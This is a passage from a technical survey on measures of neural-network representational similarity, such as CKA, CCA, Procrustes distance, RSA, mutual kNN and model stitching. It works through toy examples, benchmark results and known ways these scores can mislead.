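Kornblith and colleagues showed that CKA and CCA can both be written as a sum over pairs of main directions, one from each network, of how well the two directions line up. CCA (with squared correlations) weights all pairs equally, whereas linear CKA weights each pair by the product of the variances along its two directions. A layer's few strongest directions can therefore almost entirely determine the CKA score.

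Kernel CKA replaces the dot product with another similarity function, usually the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between two inputs and σ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. The computation then centres the resulting tables by rows and columns. Kornblith and colleagues set σ to a fraction of the median distance, which keeps the measure invariant to uniform scaling. At 0.8 of the median, the RBF score for A and C is about 0.87. At 0.2 it is 1.00, but only because each input is then similar to nothing except itself in both tables. A very small σ gives high scores to almost any two layers whose inputs are well separated.

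CKA is appropriate when a researcher counts the relative strength of directions as part of the representation. One reason to count it is that many practical readouts depend on it. *Bayesian Comparisons Between Representations* (Schütt, 2024) analyses linear readouts that favour small weights, as ridge regression does. Their predictions depend on the layer only through its Gram matrix. Such a readout works equally well from A and B, but from C it learns to use the tripled unit more easily.

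The objection is that the network itself may not depend on these strengths. Because of the scaling symmetry of ReLU layers described earlier, A and C could come from two networks that compute exactly the same function, yet CKA between them is 0.78. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) makes the general point that scaling or duplicating units changes how much they contribute to linear CKA, and that the function does not determine those contributions. Nine copies of A's second unit would have the same effect as tripling it. As a remedy, the paper studies removing these freedoms before computing CKA. Kornblith and colleagues could answer that training does not choose scales at random, since they found the strong directions to be consistent across seeds. That answer is about what training tends to produce, while the objection is about what a network computes.

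### Procrustes distance: ignoring rotation

Orthogonal Procrustes analysis rotates one table until it fits the other as closely as possible and measures what remains:

d(X, Y) = min ‖XQ − Y‖, over all rotations Q

The best rotation comes from the singular value decomposition of XᵀY. If s is the sum of the singular values of XᵀY, then

d² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2s

This second form also works for layers of different widths.

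In the example, AᵀC has singular values 2 and 6, so s is 8. With ‖A‖² = 4 and ‖C‖² = 20, the squared distance is 4 + 20 − 16 = 8, and the distance is 2.83. No rotation improves the fit because the two tables are already aligned. For A and B, the distance is 0.

Plain Procrustes distance does not ignore uniform scaling. The distance from A to a copy of A with every entry doubled is 2, although the two have the same shape. Researchers who don't want overall size to count divide each table by its own size first. The comparison then depends only on the Procrustes cosine,

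s / (‖X‖ ‖Y‖)

which for A and C is 8 / (2 × 4.47) ≈ 0.89. The remaining distance is √(2 − 2 × 0.894) ≈ 0.46. The same cosine appears in the literature as normalized Bures similarity, and the angle that has this cosine, about 27 degrees for A and C, is the angular shape metric.

Procrustes distance satisfies the triangle inequality, which means that the distance between two networks is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third. One minus CKA, the usual score, can violate this inequality, although the angle whose cosine is CKA does not. The inequality matters for clustering networks or finding their average, and it motivates the approach in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021), which the section on populations discusses further. Procrustes distance becomes stricter when fewer transformations are permitted. For example, if Q may only reorder the units,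 the distance compares single units.

### RSA: invariances that depend on the distance

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience, where a researcher may want to compare a monkey's neurons with a human brain scan but has no way to pair up the measurements. The review *Representational geometry* describes how RSA works without pairing them. For each system, the researcher makes a table of how much its responses differ between every pair of inputs, then correlates the two tables.

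The steps are:

1. choose a distance and compute it for every pair of inputs in each network;
2. keep each pair once, which gives n(n − 1)/2 distances per network;
3. correlate the two lists.

The researcher chooses both the distance and the type of correlation, as *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* notes, whereas CKA and Procrustes fix them by definition. These choices can greatly affect the result, as the example shows. Its four inputs form six pairs. In A, the two pairs of opposite inputs (1 with 2, and 3 with 4) are 2 apart and the other four pairs are 1.41 apart. In C, inputs 1 and 2 are still 2 apart, inputs 3 and 4 are 6 apart, and the other four pairs are 3.16 apart.

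| Distance | Correlation | RSA between A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | Pearson | 0.32 |
| Euclidean | Spearman | 0 |
| Squared Euclidean | Pearson | 0.45 |
| Cosine | Pearson | 1 |

The Pearson correlation is low because one of the two longest distances in A is the shortest in C. Spearman's correlation uses only the order of the distances, and the contributions of the two opposite pairs cancel exactly because one pair now has the longest distance and the other the shortest. Cosine distance depends only on the direction of each row from the origin. Tripling the second unit doesn't change these directions because every input activates just one unit.

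The original RSA work measured the similarity between inputs by the Pearson correlation of their activations across units, then compared the resulting tables with Spearman's correlation. This version of RSA ignores scaling but not rotation, because it subtracts each input's average over the units, and a rotation changes that average. In B, input 1 has the value 0.71 on both units, so its activations don't vary and its correlation with other inputs is undefined. With Euclidean or cosine distance, RSA ignores rotation and gives 1 for A and B.

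Schütt notes that RSA and CKA are exactly equivalent in some cases. One such case starts from squared Euclidean distances. Subtracting the row and column means from the full distance table and adding back the overall mean gives the centred Gram matrix times −2. Linear CKA is the cosine similarity between two tables centred this way. For A and C it is 0.78, while the ordinary correlation between the same squared distances is 0.45. These values differ only because of the centring and whether the diagonal is included.

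RSA is most useful when one of the systems provides only distances, such as human judgments of how similar two pictures are, or when a researcher has a reason to prefer a particular distance measure. A researcher who tries several combinations of settings and reports only the highest score has much weaker evidence of similarity.

### Mutual kNN: ignoring anything that keeps neighbours

The last measure discards the sizes of distances altogether. For each input i, it finds the k other inputs nearest to i in each network and counts how many appear in both sets:

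Mutual kNN = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

N_X(i) is the set of i's k nearest neighbours in X. A score of 0.3 with k = 10 means that, on average, three of an input's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both networks. As *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) explains, the measure compares which inputs are neighbours, not how far away they are.

With k = 2, the neighbours of input 1 in A are inputs 3 and 4. In C, its nearest neighbour is input 2, and inputs 3 and 4 tie for second place. However the tie is broken, A and C share one of input 1's two neighbours. The same is true of input 2. Inputs 3 and 4 have the same two neighbours, inputs 1 and 2, in both A and C. The average overlap between A and C is (0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.75, and between A and B it is 1.

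With k = 1, the score in this example is not well defined, because every input in A has two equally near neighbours and the score depends on how ties are broken. A and C score 0.5 if the lower-numbered input is always chosen, but 0.25 on average if the choice is random and independent in each table. The definition in *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) therefore includes a fixed tie-breaking rule. It also limits k to at most n − 2, because with k = n − 1 every other input is a neighbour and the score is always 1.

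*Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) confirms that the score approaches 1 as k approaches the size of the whole set, and reports that Huh and colleagues used k = 10. Their set had 1,024 inputs, so each neighbourhood contained about 1 percent of the others. In the example, each neighbourhood contains two of the three other inputs, so picking neighbours at random would give 0.67 on average, only slightly below the score of 0.75. A mutual kNN score is therefore hard to interpret without both k and the number of inputs.

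The choice of distance affects this score too. Some implementations first scale every row to length 1, so nearness depends on the angle between rows. A and C then have identical neighbours and score 1.

Mutual kNN is unaffected by many changes that no linear map could produce. If a layer sorts photographs into well-separated groups, each with more than k members, moving one group much further from the rest does not change any photograph's k nearest neighbours, though it could change CKA considerably. Mutual kNN is suitable when researchers want to know whether two networks place the same inputs closest together, for instance when one processes images and the other their captions, and nobody expects their distances to be on the same scale. It does not measure how the groups are arranged relative to one another.

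### One pair, many scores

| Measure | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Highest correlation between single units (size) | 0.71 | 1 |
| CCA, SVCCA (99 percent) and PWCCA | 1 | 1 |
| Procrustes cosine | 1 | 0.89 |
| RBF CKA (σ = 0.8 of the median distance) | 1 | 0.87 |
| Linear CKA | 1 | 0.78 |
| Mutual kNN (k = 2, Euclidean) | 1 | 0.75 |
| RSA (Euclidean, Pearson) | 1 | 0.32 |

All these scores are correct. Every measure except the comparison of single units gives 1 for A and B, in most cases because rotation does not affect the measure. Rotation can affect PWCCA in general, but here all the canonical correlations are 1, so the weights make no difference. The scores for C differ because tripling one unit affects each measure differently.

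Three of the measures differ in the exponent they apply to the spread along each direction. The spreads along A's two directions are in the ratio 1 to 1, and those along C's are in the ratio 1 to 3. CCA rescales every direction to the same spread, which removes this difference. The Procrustes cosine uses the spreads themselves, and the cosine of the angle between (1, 1) and (1, 3) is 0.89. Linear CKA uses variances, the squares of the spreads, so it compares (1, 1) with (1, 9) and gets 0.78. Comparing the lists directly works here because the main directions of A and C coincide. If C's second unit kept growing, both cosines would fall towards 0.71 but never below it, since that unit accounts for half of A's variance.

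Another reason RSA is lower is that it uses a correlation. The two cosines compare quantities that can't be negative, so they tend to be well above zero even when the layers have little in common. A correlation first subtracts the average distance in each table, so a pair of inputs can lower the score as well as raise it. Five of the six pairs are on the same side of the average in both tables. But inputs 1 and 2 are further apart than average in A and much closer than average in C, and this pair cancels almost half of the agreement from the other five.

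The same two layers can have a CKA of 0.78 and an RSA of 0.32, and neither score is high or low by itself. Comparing scores from different measures is meaningless without a reference point for each.

### How CKA became the standard

Kornblith and colleagues needed a way to judge similarity measures without knowing how similar any two layers really are. They reasoned that if two networks have the same architecture and differ only in their starting weights, layer 4 of the first should resemble layer 4 of the second more than it resembles any other layer of the second network. A useful measure should therefore match each layer to its counterpart.

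They trained ten convolutional networks with ten layers each on CIFAR-10, small photographs in ten classes. On average, the networks classified 89.4 percent of test images correctly. For every layer of every network, they found the most similar layer in each of the other nine networks and recorded whether it was the corresponding one. They excluded the output layer, leaving nine candidates, so a random guess would be right 11.1 percent of the time. They computed the similarities on the training images to give the CCA methods as many inputs as possible.

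| Measure | Corresponding layer found (percent) |
|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4 |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6 |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9 |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1 |
| PWCCA | 11.1 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 |
| Linear CKA without normalization | 22.2 |
| Linear CKA | 99.3 |
| RBF CKA, σ = 0.2 of the median distance | 80.6 |
| RBF CKA, σ = 0.4 | 99.1 |
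| RBF CKA, σ = 0.8 | 99.3 |

CKA matched almost every layer to its corresponding layer, while most of the CCA methods did no better than guessing. CCA with the mean correlation did much worse than guessing. It consistently gave the highest score to a wrong layer, probably because layers with more units score higher whatever they represent. Kornblith and colleagues tried other cut-offs for SVCCA, but none revealed the correspondence between layers.

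Two other results help explain CKA's success. The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) is linear CKA without the division by the sizes of the Gram matrices. It found the right layer in 22.2 percent of cases, so correcting for overall scale is essential. Linear regression, which accounts for the variance of only one of the two layers, scored between CCA and CKA.

The result was less one-sided for Transformers, the architecture of most language models. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten translation models from English to German and compared the 12 sublayers of their encoders, the part that processes the English sentence. They repeated the test at each of the four points in a sublayer where activations can be recorded. All the measures did far better than random guessing, which would be right 8.3 percent of the time.

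| Measure | After layer normalization | After scaling | After attention or feed-forward step | After residual addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 87.8 | 87.8 | 95.3 | 95.2 |
| PWCCA | 88.5 | 88.9 | 96.1 | 87.0 |
| Linear CKA | 78.6 | 95.6 | 86.0 | 73.6 |
| RBF CKA, σ = 0.4 | 92.3 | 96.5 | 89.1 | 98.1 |

In the Transformers, linear CKA did worse than CCA at three of the four points. These comparisons used 75,804 tokens as rows and layers of equal width, so CCA avoided the problems it has with wide layers and layers of unequal width. The convolutional result therefore doesn't show that CCA is a bad measure everywhere. However, Kornblith and colleagues also found that the scaling step gives attention and feed-forward sublayers different feature scales, consistently across seeds. CCA misses this pattern because it ignores feature scale by design.

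CKA probably persuaded other researchers because it also gave interpretable results where nobody knew the answer in advance. When Kornblith and colleagues compared networks of different architectures, CKA showed the layers of the deeper network fitting in between those of the shallower one, while the other measures showed no meaningful correspondence. They also made networks deeper by repeating layers. At eight times the original depth, CKA showed that more than half of the layers were very similar to the last one, as if they did nothing. To check this, they trained simple classifiers on each layer's activations and found that accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network.

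The layer test assumes that corresponding layers do the same work, which comparisons are partly meant to find out. It also requires only that the corresponding layer score highest, so a measure could pass even if all its values were far too high. Passing does not show that a CKA of 0.8 means the same thing in two different studies. Later benchmarks, covered in the next section, test the measures against other criteria.

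### From the question to the measure

According to *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026), a measure's invariances determine which readouts from a layer it treats as equivalent. A researcher can therefore first decide what the next layer, or a person, should be able to get from the representation, then choose a measure that ignores only the differences that don't matter for that purpose.

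| Question | Suitable measure | What it ignores | Precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a linear readout obtain the same information from both layers? | CCA, or SVCCA if many directions are mostly noise | Any invertible linear map (SVCCA only if the same directions survive the cut-off) | Use many more inputs than units |
| How much of one layer's main content does another layer share? | PWCCA or linear regression | Uniform scaling; linear regression also ignores rotation | State the direction of the comparison, since the score is asymmetric |
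| Which layer of one network corresponds to a given layer of another? | Linear CKA, with RBF CKA as a check | Rotation and uniform scaling | A few strong directions can decide the score |
| How far apart are several networks, for clustering or averaging? | Procrustes distance | Rotation, and uniform scaling after division by size | State whether the tables were scaled first |
| Does a network arrange inputs as a brain or human judges do? | RSA | Depends on the distance | Fix the distance and the correlation in advance |
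| Do two networks agree on which inputs are most alike? | Mutual kNN | Anything that keeps each input's nearest neighbours | Report k, the number of inputs and the distance |
| Do the networks contain the same individual units? | Matching of single units | Order and scale of the units | Do not use a measure that ignores rotation |

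## Testing whether a similarity measure can be trusted

Researchers have no true similarity to check a score against, so they test measures on comparisons where they have reason to expect one pair of layers to score higher than another. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways of doing this. In grounding by design, researchers build the networks so that some pairs should be more alike, as Kornblith and colleagues did in their layer-matching test. In grounding by prediction, researchers compare the networks' answers and expect lower similarity scores where the answers differ more.

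Both approaches rest on assumptions that can fail, so success on one test is weak evidence that a measure is reliable in general.

### Sensitivity and specificity

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, borrowed two requirements from statistics. A measure should be sensitive, meaning it responds to changes that affect what a network can do, and specific, meaning it does not respond to other changes. They began with a rough test of each requirement on BERT language models.

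The specificity test compared BERT-Base models that differed only in seed, assuming that the seed matters little. Under PWCCA, the seventh layers of two such models were further apart than layer 7 was from any other layer of its own network. CKA did better, with the two seventh layers closer together than layers 7 and 10 of the same network. Under Procrustes distance, the two seventh layers were closer together than layers of the same network only when those layers were four or five steps apart.

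For the sensitivity test, Ding and colleagues deleted directions from BERT's last layer, starting with those of lowest variance. They trained a linear classifier on what remained to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They counted a deletion as detected once the distance between the full and reduced layers exceeded the average distance between two models trained with different seeds.

| Measure | Directions deleted before detection (percent) | Classifier accuracy at that point (percent) |
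|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55 | 75 |
| Procrustes distance | about 85 | 70 |
| CKA | 97 | 63 |

The classifier scored 80 percent on the full layer, compared with 50 percent for guessing. CKA did not change detectably until more than half of that advantage was gone.

These tests assume that researchers already know which changes matter. Ding and colleagues therefore replaced the assumption with a measurement:

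1. collect representations that differ in seed, layer or number of deleted directions;
2. measure one ability for each of them, such as the accuracy of a classifier trained on it, and take the best as the reference;
3. for every other representation, record the gap in ability to the reference and the distance to the reference;
4. compute the rank correlation between the gaps and the distances.

The best representation is a better reference than a poor one because poor representations can fail in different ways, so two of them may have the same accuracy and still be far apart.

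The table shows the Spearman correlations for language models. A value of 1 would mean that the distances and the gaps in ability rank the representations identically. Ding and colleagues did not expect values near 1, because a representation supports many abilities and each test covers one.

| What varied | Ability | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining seed and layer | Matching questions with answers | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
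| Pretraining seed and layer | Judging film reviews | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Pretraining seed and deleted directions | Judging film reviews | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Sentence pairs with misleading word overlap | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Sentence pairs with antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Sentence pairs with numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

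Procrustes distance was never far behind the best measure, and Ding and colleagues recommend it as a foundation for new ones. But its lead is small. It averaged 0.58 over the language tests, compared with 0.56 for CKA and 0.54 for PWCCA.

The test on misleading sentence pairs undermines the assumption behind the first specificity test. It used 100 copies of one pretrained BERT model, each fine-tuned on the same task with a different seed. The copies did about equally well on ordinary sentence pairs, but their accuracy on the misleading ones ranged from 0 to nearly 60 percent. Distances computed only from ordinary sentences still correlated with this accuracy, most strongly for PWCCA and least for CKA. So PWCCA's sensitivity to the seed, which at first looked like a fault, partly reflects real differences between the networks.

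All three measures did badly in the last two rows. Ding and colleagues could compute only two of them for image classifiers, and those two did no better on corrupted photographs (0.06 for Procrustes and 0.04 for CKA). Ding and colleagues suggest that accuracy may have varied too little in these cases, and they offer the cases as a challenge for future measures.

### ReSi: six tests and no overall winner

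Ding and colleagues compared only accuracies. The ReSi benchmark adds a test based on individual answers and four tests based on how the networks were built.

| Test | What ReSi compares | What a good measure should do |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy difference | Ten networks that differ only in seed | Score pairs lower when their accuracies differ more |
| Output difference | The same ten networks | Score pairs lower when their individual answers differ more |
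| Label randomization | Groups trained with different proportions of random labels | Score pairs within a group higher than pairs across groups |
| Shortcuts | Groups trained with an added cue that gives away the label more or less reliably | The same |
| Augmentation | Groups trained with different amounts of artificially altered data | The same |
| Layer monotonicity | Layers of a single network | Score layers lower the further apart they are |

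ReSi applies 24 measures to 14 architectures and seven datasets. Seven of the architectures process images, three process language, and four process graphs, which are items joined by links, such as papers that cite one another. In the first two tests, a measure's result is a Spearman correlation. In the group tests, ReSi ranks all pairs of networks by similarity and computes how consistently pairs from the same group come first. A perfect ranking scores 1, and an uninformative measure scores roughly the proportion of pairs from the same group, which is 0.44 for two groups of five networks.

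No measure ranked first in all three domains. Linear CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. The best measure for images was Jaccard similarity, a little-used measure similar to mutual kNN that divides the number of shared neighbours by the number of distinct neighbours in the two sets combined. Neighbour-based measures also did well on graphs. Procrustes distance ranked in the top half in all three domains, consistent with the results of Ding and colleagues.

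Even within one architecture, a measure's result depended on the test. For BERT on film reviews, CKA had a correlation of 0.48 with differences in output but −0.06 with differences in accuracy. PWCCA's correlation with differences in accuracy was −0.33, so networks with a larger gap in accuracy tended to score as more similar. PWCCA scored a perfect 1.00 at ordering BERT's layers but 0.11 at ordering those of ResNet18, an image classifier.

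Small differences in these tables mean little. Even if the 45 pairs among ten networks were independent, two unrelated lists of 45 values would typically have a correlation of about 0.15, positive or negative. The pairs are not independent, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. In the accuracy test on ResNet18, for example, CKA's 0.36 is not clearly better than the 0.21 of Procrustes distance.

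Preprocessing can matter as much as the choice of measure. ReSi includes two versions of Procrustes distance that differ only in whether they first scale each table to the same overall size. For the BERT networks trained on random labels, the scaled version scored 0.49 and the unscaled version 0.86. For differences in output between graph networks, the scaled version did much better, scoring 0.63 against −0.18. Overall size appears to be informative for the BERT networks but to obscure the relevant differences between the graph networks.

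Apart from the layer test, ReSi uses only the last hidden layer, so its rankings may not hold for earlier layers. Klabunde and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't fully control what a network learns. For example, networks in a group trained with an unreliable shortcut may use it to different degrees.

### Comparing whole networks and whole families

A single layer may not show how two networks differ, so Khandaita and Gerken (2026), in *From Layers to Networks*, combine several layers before comparing. They convert each layer's table of similarities between inputs into probabilities of stepping from one input to another, multiply the resulting tables for the chosen layers, and apply CKA to the products. They aim to keep the relations between inputs that the layers share and suppress those specific to one layer.

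On ReSi's accuracy test for BERT, this measure reached 0.43, while the best of the 24 earlier measures reached 0.35. On Ding and colleagues' two challenge tests, it scored 0.41 for antonyms and 0.20 for numbers, compared with previous bests of 0.24 and 0.12. (Khandaita and Gerken label these values as Kendall correlations, but their figures for the older measures match Ding and colleagues' Spearman correlations, so they have probably swapped the labels.)

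These gains are encouraging but probably somewhat overstated. Layers spread across the network worked best for predicting accuracy, while the deepest layers were best for predicting individual outputs, and a researcher comparing two new networks would not know in advance which layers to use. The measure also did worse than plain CKA on BERT's output differences (0.40 against 0.48), and Khandaita and Gerken concede that it has no general advantage.

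In *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026) used a different criterion. They grouped 35 image models, all trained on the same ImageNet dataset, into families by architecture and training method, then tested how well each similarity measure separated the families. Their main statistic, d′, is the average similarity within families minus the average similarity between families, divided by the typical spread of the scores.

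| Measure | d′ |
|---|---|
| RSA | 3.95 |
| Linear CKA | 3.91 |
| Soft matching of single units | 3.59 |
| Procrustes | 2.96 |
| Linear regression | 2.09 |
| PWCCA | 1.55 |
| SVCCA | 1.02 |

Soft matching pairs the units of two layers, even if the layers have different widths. Measures with more freedom to transform one layer into the other generally separated the families less well. Ranked by how well they separated the families, CKA, Procrustes and PWCCA fall in the reverse of their order on the misleading sentence pairs.

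A sound measure can have a low d′. If all families make the same information available to a linear readout, a measure of that information should give high scores across families. Wu and colleagues do not determine whether the weak separation comes from the measures or from real agreement between the models. Their test is therefore most useful for classifying models by design and training.

Wu and colleagues also combined the measures by treating each measure's scores as a network of links between models and repeatedly strengthening the links that several measures support. The combined scores had a d′ of 12.42, more than three times that of the best single measure, whereas simple averaging gave no comparable gain. Part of the improvement may come from the method itself, since strengthening links between models with common neighbours makes clusters tighter. Wu and colleagues note that researchers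 still need the individual measures to identify which property the models in a cluster share.

### Moving CKA without changing behaviour

Benchmarks test average performance, so a similarity measure that does well on them can still make large errors on a particular pair of networks. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) shows how to produce such errors deliberately.

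They copy a layer's activation table and move some of the inputs by the same distance c in the same direction. If the next layer's weights are perpendicular to that direction, the move has no effect on the network's output. Let S be the inputs that stay in place and ρ their share of all inputs. As c grows, linear CKA between the original table and the copy approaches

ρ/(1 − ρ) · (‖mean of S‖² / mean of ‖x‖²) · √D

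Here x is an input's activations in the centred original table. D is the effective number of dimensions, which equals the number of directions if all of them have the same variance and is lower if a few have most of the variance.

The Gram matrices explain the formula. When some points are moved far enough, the move determines almost all of the copy's Gram matrix, which then shows little more than which points moved. CKA therefore mostly measures whether the original layer already separated those points from the rest.

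Davari and colleagues tested CKA on a small photograph classifier by shifting the activations for all images of one class in a direction that kept the classes as separable as before. CKA between the original and altered activations fell towards 0, although a single linear classifier still sorted both versions with more than 90 percent accuracy. RBF CKA had the same weakness in an artificial example, except when its kernel was very narrow. That setting makes it less informative in general.

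They then trained a network to produce CKA values they chose. The training objective rewarded it for reproducing its original outputs and for matching a target map, a grid of CKA scores between every pair of its layers. Accuracy was 85.9 percent originally, 85.5 percent after they raised linear CKA between all layers, and 85.4 percent after they lowered it. They also made the maps resemble a Christmas tree and a goblin, with almost no loss of accuracy.

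*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports a similar result in language models, which were trained to have low CKA with one another so that they would work differently. Their CKA fell, but their outputs remained very similar. The gradients of the prediction error, which depend on how later layers use the activations, also stayed similar between models. The same objective did change the gradients of image classifiers, so lowering CKA only sometimes changes a network's function.

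Noise can have the same effect without any training. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) considers a layer with k dimensions and a rotated copy of it with strong random noise added. With P inputs, linear CKA between the layer and the copy can fall to √(k/P) or less. For 25 dimensions and 10,000 inputs, √(k/P) is 0.05. The noise makes each input similar only to itself, which hides the relations between inputs even though the copy still contains the original signal.

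*From Plato to Aristotle* proves that CKA can also fall when an increasing function stretches all distances without changing their order. Two networks could therefore agree on every nearest neighbour and still fail a test based on CKA.

Researchers can therefore check an unexpectedly low CKA in several ways:

- **A displaced group:** plot the inputs along the two directions of highest variance. In the network that Davari and colleagues manipulated, many inputs from one class lay far from everything else.
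- **Irrelevant noise:** fit a linear map from the noisier layer to the other and test it on new inputs. If the map predicts the other layer well, the shared signal is still present.
- **Stretched distances:** compute mutual kNN, or RSA with Spearman's correlation. Both should remain high if only the lengths of the distances have changed.
- **Any of these:** compare the networks' outputs, including on unfamiliar inputs.

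An unexpectedly high CKA between layers is worth checking with the same plot and comparison of outputs, because Davari and colleagues could raise the score as easily as lower it.

Davari and colleagues say they don't mean to discredit CKA, and that the transformations they studied may never arise in many applications. Nobody trains ordinary networks to reach a particular CKA score. They urge more caution with models whose training procedure is unknown, such as those downloaded from a public collection.

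### When a few inputs decide the score

One distortion of CKA arises in ordinary training. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020), by Nguyen and colleagues, used CKA maps to study very wide and very deep networks. The maps contained a large square of later layers that all appeared nearly identical, a pattern known as block structure, which suggested that these layers added little. According to Davari and colleagues, Nguyen and colleagues found in 2022 that the pattern came from a few inputs that had similar characteristics and dominated the representations.

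A constructed example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose two networks receive the same 1,000 inputs. For 990 of them, each network produces activations of length 1, spread at random over 25 directions and unrelated to the other network's. For the remaining ten, each network produces activations of length 10, all in a single direction outside those 25. Linear CKA between the two layers is then about 0.96, but it falls to about 0.03 if those ten inputs are removed.

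The ten inputs have this much influence because a Gram matrix contains products of activations, and CKA multiplies one network's products by the other's. If an input's activations become ten times as long in both networks, its product with itself becomes 100 times as large in each, and that entry's contribution to CKA grows by a factor of 10,000.

If the large activations occur in only one network, CKA falls instead. For 10,000 inputs and a layer with 25 effective dimensions, Davari and colleagues' formula implies that CKA falls towards about 0.0005 as one input of ordinary length is moved ever further away in one network, while the other 9,999 stay where they are. The move has to be large, since CKA would still be about 0.7 with the input at about 45 times the ordinary length, in a direction that no other input uses.

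To detect this problem, a researcher can centre the table, compute the length of each row, and check what proportion of the total squared length comes from the longest 1 percent of rows. In the constructed example, it is about half. The researcher can then recompute CKA without those inputs. If the score changes greatly, the original score mainly reflected those few inputs. That may still be a real finding, since both networks do respond unusually to them, so both scores belong in the report.

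Davari and colleagues also tested whether wide networks need block structure. They trained wide versions of the image classifier ResNet-34 to reproduce the CKA map of a narrow one. The block structure disappeared, and accuracy changed by at most 0.6 percentage points. A network's block structure is therefore poor evidence of how well it performs.

### Stitching two networks together

Model stitching replaces the comparison of tables with a practical test of whether one network can use another's representation. Lenc and Vedaldi introduced it in 2015, and Bansal and colleagues developed it further in 2021. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, describe the usual procedure for two networks of the same design:

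1. take the first network, the sender, up to a chosen layer;
2. take the second network, the receiver, from the following layer onwards;
3. join them with a small new layer, the stitch;
4. keep all the original weights fixed and train only the stitch on the task;
5. compare the accuracy of the combined network on test data with that of the receiver alone.

The loss of accuracy is the measure of dissimilarity. If there is no loss, the two networks count as compatible at that layer.

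In convolutional networks, the stitch usually computes new channels as weighted sums of the old ones, using the same weights at every position in the image, with normalization before and after to adjust the scale. A more powerful stitch could solve part of the task itself, and we would learn less about the sender. With such a simple stitch, the method is about as permissive as linear regression, but errors matter according to how they affect the receiver's accuracy. The result can also depend on direction, because network B may be able to use A's representation when A can't use B's.

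A failed stitch is hard to interpret because the representations may be incompatible, or training may not have found a suitable stitch. Successful stitches also raised doubts. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) extended the method to layers of different shapes and found that small image classifiers could reach high accuracy when stitched in unexpected combinations. Smith and colleagues point out that these included joining a late layer of one network to a much earlier layer of another.

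### Compatible networks with different information

Smith and colleagues directly tested whether compatible networks contain the same information, using images of handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. In the main dataset, each digit always had its own colour, so either shape or colour was enough to identify it. They trained one network on images where only the shape predicted the label and another on images where only the colour did.

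They then joined the front of the colour network to the back of the shape network and trained the stitch on the main dataset. At every layer they tried, the combined network was more accurate than the shape network alone. The two networks were compatible by the usual criterion, although one had learned to classify by colour and the other by shape.

One objection was that the colour network might still pass some shape information to its later layers, even though it did not need it. Smith and colleagues therefore trained a sender on plain coloured images with no digits. They joined it to a receiver trained on grey digits, and used only the coloured images to train and test the stitch. The combined network reached 100 percent accuracy, compared with 99.0 percent for the receiver on its own digits.

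Finally, they replaced the sender's activations with artificial ones. They created ten random vectors, one per class, and added random noise to each to make 6,000 activations per class. Stitching these into the shape network also caused no loss of accuracy. In larger experiments, they also stitched a network trained on ImageNet photographs together with one trained on birdsong.

These results make sense because the receiver's later layers already sort certain activations into ten classes. If the sender's activations also form ten separate clusters, for whatever reason, the stitch only has to map each cluster to a region that the receiver assigns to the right class.

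As Smith and colleagues acknowledge, the experiments with plain colours and random vectors differ from normal stitching because they train the stitch on a different task from the receiver's. But the first experiment used the standard procedure and also failed to distinguish the two networks. That result supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's title might suggest. Successful stitching shows that the receiver can use the sender's activations to solve the task on the given data, but it is not evidence that the two networks rely on the same features of the input.

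One way to find the difference is to test the stitched network on images where colour and shape disagree. If it classifies by colour while the receiver classifies by shape, they use different information. Another is to train the stitch to reproduce the receiver's activations for each image, without using the labels. A colour-only representation could then reproduce the average activations for a digit, but not the differences between two ways of writing it. Smith and colleagues measured the numerical rank of the activations after the first receiving layer, which is roughly the number of independent directions they occupy. At some layers, the rank differed between senders that were equally compatible.

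Other researchers have tried to repair the method. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Model Stitching by Functional Latent Alignment*, propose a different criterion for training the stitch. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2026) accepts Smith and colleagues' finding and explains it by saying that standard stitching ignores the networks' invariances, the changes to an input that leave a network's response the same. For example, changing the background colour should alter the response of a colour network but not that of a shape network. The paper proposes a form of stitching that takes these invariances into account, which would address the colour and shape case. However, researchers would have to decide which changes to the input to test, so they could still miss a shortcut they did not suspect.

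## Correcting scores for chance and for searching over layers

Two unrelated representations rarely score zero. The average score for such pairs is a measure's null baseline. For linear CKA, the normalized overlap between two Gram matrices, this baseline can exceed 0.5 and depends on the sizes of the activation matrices, so comparing the raw scores of small and large networks can be misleading.

### The chance score of CKA

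Suppose X and Y are tables with n inputs and d units, filled with independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Their Gram matrices K and L contain the dot products between all pairs of inputs.

A diagonal entry of K is the dot product of an input with itself, which is a sum of d squares, so it is about d. An off-diagonal entry is a sum of d products that are negative as often as positive, so it averages 0 and its square averages d.

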